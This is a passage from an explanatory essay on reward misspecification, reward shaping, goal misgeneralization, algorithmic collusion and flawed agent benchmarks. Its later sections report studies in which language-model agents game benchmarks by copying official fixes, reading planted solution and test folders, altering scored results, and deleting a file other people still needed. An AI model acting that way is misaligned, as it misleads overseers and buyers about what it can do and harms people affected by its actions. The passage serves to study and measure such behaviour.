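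Wrong feedback is harder to deal with, because collecting more of it does not help. Suppose the hospital's survey overstates the robot's performance by half a point on average, and individual ratings also vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. After 10,000 ratings, the random error in the average is only about 0.01 points, but the half-point error remains, so the hospital will be very confident of the wrong number. If the robot keeps learning from the survey, the survey becomes another proxy for its performance. A single wrong answer can also cause trouble, as when a remote assistant misinforms a driverless car about the road.

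### What an error costs before someone corrects it

A simple model of the cost multiplies four factors:

total loss = events per unit per day × loss per event × number of units × days until correction.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does part of this calculation for language models. It multiplies the number of queries by the probability of failure per query to get the expected number of failures.

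Suppose each robot pulls out a drip line once every 200 days on average and each incident costs $400, an expected loss of $2 per robot per day. In a supervised trial with one robot, where an engineer fixes the fault after five days, the expected loss is $10. With 500 robots and a correction after 60 days, it is $60,000. Each robot makes the mistake equally often in both cases, but the second case has 500 times as many robots and the correction takes 12 times as long.

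Shared software raises the number of units affected, because every copy has the same objective and therefore the same error. If the hospital had bought 50 robots from each of ten makers who wrote their objectives independently, an error by one maker would affect only 50 robots. Slow detection, often caused by late or unrecorded outcomes, raises the number of days the error persists.

Shared software can also make failures coincide. The expected number of failures is the same whether or not they are independent, but the worst day can be worse if they coincide. For example, 500 robots with the same objective might all block the corridors during the same fire alarm, which could do much more harm than 500 obstructions at different times.

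On the other hand, a large fleet encounters rare cases sooner. A fleet that drives two million miles a week takes three and a half days on average to encounter an error that occurs once per million miles, and has an 86% chance of doing so within the first week. Engineers can then correct every car with one update, whereas when a human driver has an accident, it is mostly that driver who learns from it.

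The cost model can take this into account. Suppose nurses report one incident in ten, engineers start work after the third report, and the diagnosis and repair take 20 days. The third report then comes after about 30 incidents on average, whatever the size of the fleet:

| Robots | Days until third report | Days until correction | Total loss | Loss per robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,000 | 6,020 | $12,040 | $12,040 |
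| 500 | 12 | 32 | $32,000 | $64 |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 21.2 | $212,000 | $42 |

The loss before the third report is about $12,000 whatever the fleet's size, because a larger fleet produces reports proportionally faster. Only the loss during the repair grows with the fleet. With 5,000 robots, shortening the repair from 20 days to two would reduce the total loss from $212,000 to $32,000. A large fleet can therefore avoid large losses if its operators receive reports and act on them quickly.

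If nobody reports the incidents, this advantage disappears and the loss keeps growing in proportion to the size of the fleet. A single update can also install a new error in every robot at once. Gazi and colleagues treat revision as a normal part of using reinforcement learning, with people analysing the data from one deployment before designing the next.

### Why rare success leads to reward shaping

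Sparse feedback also causes trouble during training. Suppose a robot has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a ward, and that while exploring at random it completes each step in a tenth of the attempts that get that far. In 3,000 attempts it will reach the ward about three times, which gives it very little to learn from, but it will pick up the key about 300 times. Its designers therefore have good reason to add a bonus for picking up the key. Researchers on self-driving cars often shape rewards in a similar way.

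In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested shaping in small simulated grid worlds. In one task, an agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. By the end of training, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded in 2.3% of attempts, while agents that also received hand-designed bonuses succeeded every time. When a language model wrote the bonuses, one version gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. Hand-designed bonuses did not always help either. In a task with four rooms, the success rate was 27.2% without them and 17.7% with them.

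The walking in circles need not be a failure of learning, because a bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose a delivery robot starts in the mailroom, with the lift one move away and the ward one move beyond the lift. Delivering a parcel to the ward earns 10 points and ends the run, and every reward shrinks by 10% for each move of delay. Going straight to the ward is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points.

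To speed up learning, the designers add 3 points each time the robot reaches the lift from the mailroom. Going straight to the ward is now worth 3 + 9 = 12 points. But the robot can shuttle between the mailroom and the lift forever, collecting the bonus on every second move. Shuttling is worth 3 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.81² + … = 3/0.19, or about 15.8 points, so the best policy is never to deliver anything.

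A bonus below about 2.1 points would have been safe here, but the limit depends on the building's layout. Suppose the test hall had a one-way system, so that getting back from the lift to the mailroom took three moves instead of one. Each loop would then take four moves, and looping forever would be worth only 3/(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 8.7 points. A robot that planned perfectly from this reward would deliver every parcel in the test hall, but in the hospital it would loop forever without delivering any.

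### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might represent how close the robot is to the goal. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. The robot gains points by moving to a situation with a higher potential and pays them back when it leaves.

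Suppose the lift has a potential of 3 and the mailroom and ward have potentials of zero. The robot earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points for reaching the lift. If it then returns to the mailroom, it loses 3 points one move later, which is equivalent to losing 2.7 at the start, so the round trip earns nothing. If it goes on to the ward instead, it earns 10 − 3 = 7 points, equivalent to 6.3 at the start. The direct route therefore earns 2.7 + 6.3 = 9 points, the same as without shaping.

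| Reward | Go straight to the ward | Shuttle forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery only | 9 | 0 |
| Delivery plus 3 points at the lift | 12 | 15.8 |
| Delivery plus potential-based bonus | 9 | 0 |

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this works in general. When we add up the discounted bonuses along a route, the potential added when the robot reaches each situation cancels with the potential subtracted when it leaves. After T moves, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) remains. The term −Φ(s_0) depends only on the starting situation, so it is the same for every policy. The other term shrinks to zero on an endless run if the potentials are bounded, and designers can remove it from runs that end by giving every final situation a potential of zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount,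 so it doesn't change their ranking.

The condition on final situations matters because breaking it can change the best policy. Suppose the robot can also end its run by parking at a charger one move from the mailroom, and the designers give the charger a potential of 12. Parking then earns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points, so the best policy is to park without delivering the parcel.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of shaping bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wang and colleagues note that most designers use ordinary bonuses for subgoals, which are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. This may be partly because advice is often hard to express as a potential.

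Even with a potential-based bonus, training may stop at a worse policy, as it did when Jueng's agents settled for the nearby pit. The theorem also takes the original reward as given, so shaping does not fix a reward that leaves out vases.

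## Simulation experiments that vary the objective or the environment

The delivery robot with the 3-point lift bonus would take every parcel to the ward in the test hall and none in the hospital. Blaming this on the combination of the bonus and the move takes four measurements, because the hospital might be harder for any robot and the bonus might do harm anywhere. For a robot that plans perfectly, the scores on the true objective are:

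| Reward | Test hall | Hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery only | 9 | 9 |
| Delivery plus lift bonus | 9 | 0 |

The bonus does not lower the score in the hall but lowers it by 9 points in the hospital, and amplification is the difference between those two losses. If the score had fallen by the same amount from the hall to the hospital with and without the bonus, that would only mean the hospital was a harder place to work.

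Simulations suit this kind of measurement because researchers define the true objective themselves and can rerun a task with one thing changed. But most published experiments change only the reward or only the environment, so they leave some combinations of the two untested.

### Nine flawed rewards in fixed environments

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine misspecified rewards in four simulators and scored the agents on the true rewards. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, it receives test results each day and can tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions. In the glucose simulator, it doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

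They then made the agents' neural networks larger and watched what happened to the true reward:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
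| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Minimises health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure came from a simulation in which cars on a ramp had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted a short average commute but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so nobody on the highway had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

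A hypothetical example shows how average speed and average trip time can both rise. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a 600-metre stretch of highway and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, the highway cars travel at 24 metres per second and the merging car averages 20. If it stays put, the others travel at 30. Merging gives an average speed of 23.8 metres per second and an average trip of 25.2 seconds. Staying put gives an average speed of 28.6 metres per second, but if the simulation runs for 300 seconds, the average trip is at least 33.3 seconds. The stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, which limits how much it lowers the average speed, but its delay grows for as long as it waits.

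Pan and colleagues also varied measures of capability other than network size. When they let agents in the traffic task control their acceleration more finely, the proxy score hardly changed but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that underweighted smooth movement raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. That proxy is listed as harmless in the table, so the total of five failures out of nine depends partly on which measure of capability is varied.

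In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. This matters for deployment even if the environment never changes, because a company may test one version of a system and later replace it with a more capable one.

Two of the five failures are debatable, because they depend on the true objective Pan and colleagues chose. In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored badly because the true reward also penalized the political damage from restricting people before they could see many infections. In the glucose task, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true objective was the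 patient's expected cost. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment plans added more in insulin costs than they saved in emergency visits, but many patients would presumably still choose them.

The shooting penalty in Riverraid was mostly harmless. Agents that avoided shooting survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them go indefinitely without shooting.

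Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted smaller network. They reported results for three detectors on five tasks. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

These failures can occur even when the proxy is related to the true objective. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards in most cases, even for fully trained agents. The only negative correlation they found was for the average-speed reward at the merge.

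*Correlated Proxies* (2024) turned this observation into a definition. The designers start with a reference policy, such as the one already in use, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the reference policy. The paper reused the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks and added two others. In all five, the proxy met the correlation requirement, but optimising it still led to reward hacking.

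The explanation is that optimisation changes which situations the agent encounters. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on how much this can matter. Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, and let m be the new policy's gain in proxy reward. Both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Then

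gain in true reward ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the reference policy's. It is zero if the two are identical. For a positive m, the right-hand side is at least zero when χ² ≤ m²/(1 − r²), so within that limit the new policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the old one.

Suppose the office robot used to spend 1% of its time in the lobby and now spends 20% there, with the rest of its time divided in the same proportions as before. Then χ² is about 3.6. If the change raised the proxy by one standard deviation, the limit on χ² is 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5. The robot is therefore safe at a correlation of 0.9, but at 0.5 the change could have made it worse.

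There is no guarantee if the new policy enters situations that the reference policy never entered. The correlation does not cover those situations, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

### The right reward in a harder environment

In most of the tests in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) kept the reward correct and made the environment more realistic, roughly the opposite of Pan's experiment. They listed nine challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use: learning from few samples, delays, large numbers of sensors and possible actions, safety constraints, conditions that are hidden or change over time, conflicting or poorly specified objectives, the need to act quickly, learning from old logs, and explaining decisions to operators.

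They built versions of all but the last into standard control tasks, in which an agent swings up a pole on a cart or makes a simulated body walk. They then trained two of the strongest algorithms of the time, usually for 30,000 attempts per run.

Performance fell steadily as delays in sensing or acting grew from 0 to 20 time steps. Delayed rewards did much less harm. On most tasks, scores did not drop significantly until the delay reached about 100 steps, although the humanoid's scores dropped sooner. This is somewhat reassuring about late feedback, but only for training on a correct reward. An agent that eventually receives the right reward can work out which action led to it, but if the designers never recorded a broken vase, no feedback about it will arrive.

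Faulty sensors also lowered final scores. At low fault levels, sensors that stuck at their last value lowered scores less than sensors whose signal dropped out entirely.

To test a shift between training and use, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents under normal conditions and then altered the physics, for example by changing the length of a pole or the friction of the ground. The trained policy often failed completely. When they varied the physics during training instead, wider variation slowed learning.

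They also combined most of the challenges at three levels of difficulty. These are the average scores for one of the algorithms, D4PG:

| Task | No challenges | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The easy level had delays of three steps in sensing and acting, a ten-step delay in rewards, a little noise and a 1% chance of brief sensor faults. Each of these alone had left the agents close to their best performance, but together they cut the humanoid's score by 89%. The agents were trained and scored under the same conditions, so the low scores come from the difficulty of the task rather than from distribution shift.

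Nearly all of these are capability failures. The objective would have been sound for an agent that perceived and planned perfectly, yet scores could still collapse when conditions changed. A rise in failures after release is therefore weak evidence of misspecification until someone has checked the objective.

The exception is the challenge of multiple objectives, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested by changing the reward. They write that the owners of a system often lack a clear picture of what they want, and discover other measures that matter once an agent has optimised the first. Their test reward was

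(1 − α) × task reward + α × number of safety constraints satisfied.

The constraints limited the cart's position and acceleration, and the pole's speed near the top. Raising α quickly reduced violations, but raising it too far ruined performance on the task. Choosing α poses the same weighting problem for a designer as setting the office robot's collision penalty. The experiment did not test whether an α that works well in one environment also works well in another.

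Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of change. *RobustRLlib* (2026) includes shifts in physics, sensing, actions, rewards and timing, as well as new objects, layouts and instructions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests five kinds of shift in a small grid world, including a change of reward. Before the shift, the agent loses 0.0001 points for each move and 10 for hitting an obstacle, so avoiding one obstacle is worth a detour of up to 100,000 moves. Afterwards the penalties are 0.1 and 1, which reduces the limit to 10 moves. This tests an objective that changes at deployment, whereas a misspecified reward is wrong from the beginning and the damage appears later.

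### A correct reward and a moved coin

A system can also pursue the wrong goal after training on a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

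The agent still dodged the obstacles, so it had kept its skills. It had learned to go right, which in training was indistinguishable from going to the coin. To check this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept running right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's actions therefore suggested a goal of moving right, while its reward estimates suggested a goal of reaching the wall. Neither was the intended goal, and the mismatch shows how hard it can be to tell what a trained system is pursuing.

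A success rate can hide this failure because an agent running right will often hit the moved coin by accident. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

In another of Langosco's games, the objects and the reward stayed the same between training and testing, and only the ratio of keys to chests changed. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

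Adding a few distinguishing cases to training was enough to reduce the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere in a level.

As with the missing vase penalty, extra variety would not have corrected a wrong reward. If the designers had rewarded reaching the end of the level, the agent would have received the same reward wherever the coin was.

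### Traders that learn to hold back

These agents largely had their environments to themselves, but deployed systems often share theirs with other learning systems, whose behaviour can change the result of optimising a proxy. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* in which each trading algorithm tries to maximise its own profit and cannot communicate with the others.

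In each period the traders learn the true value of a new asset and choose how much to buy or sell. Other investors trade at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. Buying more pushes the price up, so when two traders both know that an asset is underpriced, each one's purchases can reduce the other's profit.

Suppose an asset is worth $1.20 more than the market expects, and each unit that two traders buy raises its price by a cent. If both traders maximise this period's profit, each buys 40 units, the price rises by 80 cents and each earns $16. If both hold back and buy 30, the price rises by 60 cents and each earns $18. But if only one holds back, the other can earn $20.25 by buying 45, which leaves the first with $13.50. The traders will therefore keep holding back only if something prevents each from taking advantage of the other.

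Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the algorithms ended up holding back, one of which they call "artificial intelligence". Each algorithm stores the last period's price and asset value. It first learns that trading heavily is profitable, but this becomes less profitable when the others do the same. Through occasional experiments, it then learns that holding back is more profitable after a period of moderate price changes. When all the algorithms hold back, prices stay moderate and the pattern continues. Heavy trading is still the best choice after a large price change, so an algorithm that breaks the pattern triggers a period of competition that costs them all money.

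This works only if prices reveal how the others traded. Random trading therefore has to be low, and enough investors must respond to the price without trying to infer the asset's value from it.

When prices are noisier, the algorithms can reach a similar result through "artificial stupidity". Suppose heavy trading gains $100 or loses $80 with equal probability, for an average gain of $10, while light trading always earns $5. An algorithm that suffers an early loss may stop trading heavily, so its low estimate of heavy trading is never corrected. An algorithm that has an early win will keep trading heavily until its estimate falls to a realistic level. Because the effects of bad luck last longer, the algorithms drop heavy trading over time. They all benefit because their competitors have made the same mistake.

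Both routes raised the traders' profits above the competitive level. Both also made it harder for others to trade without moving the price and left prices further from the assets' true values.

Whether this is goal misspecification depends partly on whose interests count. The algorithms earned the profit their owners wanted, but the objective left out the interests of everyone else in the market. If those interests count, the first route is a fault in the objective under the test of perfect pursuit, since even perfectly rational traders can sustain it. The second is a failure of learning, because a trader that pursued its own profit perfectly would trade more heavily.

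Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that the word "collusion" implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, when Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement or intent. The objection to the word is reasonable, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and profits, so their measurements would be the same under another name.

A bigger limitation is that the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Real funds could not learn this way in a live market, although Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train such systems in simulated ones. Learning can also be faster in other settings. In Frick's (2026) *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, two simulated firms setting prices for goods with a newer algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the firms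 learned to punish price cuts severely enough to make a one-period cut unprofitable.

All the traders in the main experiments used the same algorithm with the same settings. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps collusion but is not necessary for it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a related concern that markets can cope with many individually naive traders if their mistakes are independent, but perhaps not if the traders all run the same model. Both problems arise only when several learning systems are deployed together, so a test of one algorithm against traders that do not learn would miss them.

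### Few experiments vary both

Measuring amplification requires comparing a correct and a misspecified reward both before and after a shift, and very few experiments seem to have done this. The proxy-distinguishing shift from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would suit such a comparison, but that paper studies only systems trained on the correct reward.

In the epidemic task, Pan and colleagues kept the reward that ignores political cost and increased the share of the population tested for infection. The agent had better information and earned about the same proxy reward, but its true reward fell slightly. This suggests that a change in the environment can make a flawed reward more harmful. Confirming this would require repeating the change with an agent trained on the true reward, and they report no such run.

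*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that language models that learned to hack their reward in training continued to do so in unfamiliar domains. This shows that reward hacking can survive a distribution shift, but not that the shift makes it more harmful. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a known gap between the proxy and the true reward into a cleaning task, so that researchers can measure exactly how much a mitigation helps. The same approach would also work for measuring the effect of a distribution shift.

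Experiments could start with the highway merge and vary the number of cars waiting on the ramp. At the speeds in the earlier example, blocking the ramp earns a higher average-speed reward than letting cars merge if one car is waiting. With ten cars waiting, blocking them all gives an average of 20 metres per second, while letting them merge gives 22.7. Blocking earns the higher reward only when fewer than six cars are waiting. Designers who tested the reward on busy ramps would therefore miss the flaw, and the system would strand people if it were deployed on quiet ones. If they tested it on quiet ramps and deployed it on busy ones, they would see the flaw in the test, but it would do no harm in use.

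## Evidence that benchmarks are misspecified too

Pan and colleagues could tell that their traffic agent had gone wrong because they had written down the true objective and could score every run against it. People who test language-model agents can rarely do this. An agent benchmark gives a model tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software, and uses a program to check whether each attempt passes. The designers want to know whether the model has a skill, and the program's result is a proxy for that. If the proxy is poor, the benchmark is misspecified in the same way that people worry a deployed agent's goal might be.

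Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a benchmark score supports a claim about a skill only if an agent needs that skill to get the score. Researchers audited many popular benchmarks in 2026 and found that they often don't meet this condition.

### Passing without doing the task

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a coding agent that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It maps how the benchmark runs and scores an attempt, searches for eight known kinds of flaw, and writes a working exploit. The exploit can use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task, and scored below 90% only on AgentBench.

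Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could find them. Others let the agent alter the results that the scoring program read, or accepted any answer that contained the right word. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affected every task could be enough for a near-perfect score.

This is an existence result, like Cross and colleagues' proof about proxies that rank a catastrophe highest. It shows that a model with no skill at all can get a perfect score, but it doesn't show that any particular model got its score that way.

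Benchmarks can also mark correct work as failed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the set, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. An audit that looks only at passing runs will miss these errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that benchmarks scored as failures, so it can find only work that was wrongly failed.

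### How often agents use the flaws

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 recorded runs for cases in which a benchmark exposed a shortcut and the score overstated the agent's skill. They found such cases in 67.0% of 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and in 24 of 36 runs on the AutoLab benchmark. The rate was below 22% in every other set and zero in five. Some sets contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so these percentages are not rates for whole benchmarks.

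On Frontier Science, the agents mostly found the paper that a question came from and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850 points, compared with 0.403 for the rest. Looking up the relevant paper is normally good research practice, and it spoils the score here only because the benchmark was supposed to measure whether a model could derive the answer itself.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut to affect its grade. These are their results for SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, where a task counts if any passing attempt on it was a violation:

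| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The most common violation was finding the official fix in the project's version history. The steep fall in the violation rate among the newest models may reflect better training, but Luo and colleagues do not claim this, because they did not ensure that the models had equal access to version histories or the internet. A change in the set of tasks explains only a little of the fall, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

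### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Audits of existing runs can't easily separate a model's inclination to take shortcuts from the opportunities it had. Researchers can separate the two by giving every model the same shortcut and a way to complete the task honestly.

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three small prediction problems. In one, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one device, and each source has a quirk that the measurements do not reveal. Suppose an agent has to predict how long a robot's deliveries take, and some robots are slow for no recorded reason. If the same robots appear in the training data and the public test, the agent can look up each robot's average. In BaitBench's version, a model that ignores the source can explain at most 40% of the variation in the answers, while one that looks it up can explain up to 80%. The lookup does not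 help on a hidden second test with new sources.

The second problem has near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the third, the answers are random, so an honest agent should report that it can't predict them.

Seven agents each attempted 180 runs. Two language models judged the runs and classed an average of 57.1% as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is partly an artefact, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Rates also varied widely by type of problem, from 82.5% for shared sources and 72.5% for near-copies to 16.3% for coin flips.

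The 57.1% includes both deliberate cheating and ordinary optimisation that ended up fitting a flawed proxy, because the judges were told to count both. The agents were told that the goal was to get the lowest error. An agent that pursued that goal perfectly would use the lookup, so by the test of perfect pursuit the public score is a misspecified objective. However, in 59% of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.

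Half of the runs included a prompt with instructions to do valid work and discard gains from leaked or duplicated data. The prompt reduced the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Prompts had a larger effect in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some prompts. The difference may be partly because downloading a published answer is obviously cheating, whereas averaging past results by source looks like normal statistics.

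Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided the need for judges. They took 89 tasks that an agent performs at a computer's command line, added a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and installed monitors that record any access to those files. Five models attempted every task under five different instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the files:

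| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Avoid an information leak" | "Do not open solutions or tests" | "Do not read this folder" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

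The column headings paraphrase the instructions. The general warning in the second column is the most realistic, because designers who knew about a specific flaw would usually fix it. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not lower it for Gemini.

The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret, because a note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid anyone to read them. In one task, Claude Opus 5 used the files, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Roth and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking because the monitors detect only the shortcuts that the researchers planted.

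### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

If a usable shortcut exists in a share q of tasks and an agent takes it in a share h of those, the agent takes a shortcut in q × h of all tasks. Planting a shortcut in every task sets q to 1, so the experiment measures h. At h = 17%, an agent would take a shortcut in 17% of tasks if they all had one, but in only 0.17% if one task in a hundred did. The planted-shortcut studies are therefore evidence about how agents behave when a shortcut exists, but not about how often one exists in deployment, which is what the frequency claim concerns.

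The value of h also varies a lot between tests. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other tests of reward hacking. On one, the tasks were impossible to pass without violating the specification, and all four models violated it on 78% to 100% of tasks. On the other, they hacked at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 took the planted shortcut most often of the four, but it violated the specification least often on the impossible tasks.

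More recent figures vary just as widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan on 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, another example of the vase problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That may be right, but results that do not carry over from one test to another are a weak basis for predicting how often a model will game tasks in deployment.

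*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides better evidence that h rises with the difficulty of honest work. Thaman gave 13 older models multi-step jobs, such as building a data pipeline or tracing a fault through server logs. The jobs allowed the kinds of shortcuts that common benchmark setups allow, such as reading stray files or skipping a check, and models took them in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Thaman then made the honest work longer and harder without changing the shortcuts, and the rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself.

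The rate also jumped when Thaman linked five steps into one job, because the fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check. If real jobs are longer than test jobs and harder to check, a low rate in a test could understate the rate in deployment.

### What a high score predicts

Without an anti-cheating prompt, the models in Kouremetis's study passed an average of 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A company that chose a model for its 41.5% pass rate and used it on problems with no published answers should expect a rate closer to 26.1%. BaitBench measured a similar drop directly. On the two problems with something to learn, the median increase in error from the public test to the hidden one was 1.005 for runs that the judges classed as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges could see the hidden scores, so the gap between the two groups partly reflects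 how they classified the runs. Trading backtests can also overstate performance if the model's training data includes how prices moved.

A model that buyers choose for its score on a flawed benchmark may lack a skill that the score implied. When it disappoints users for this reason, the immediate cause is a capability failure, and the misspecified objective is the score the buyers relied on. If developers also train a model on a flawed benchmark, the score becomes the model's reward, and any reward hacking it learns may persist in other settings, as in *Countdown-Code*.

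A more honest model may score lower on a benchmark. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer SWE-bench Pro tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13.

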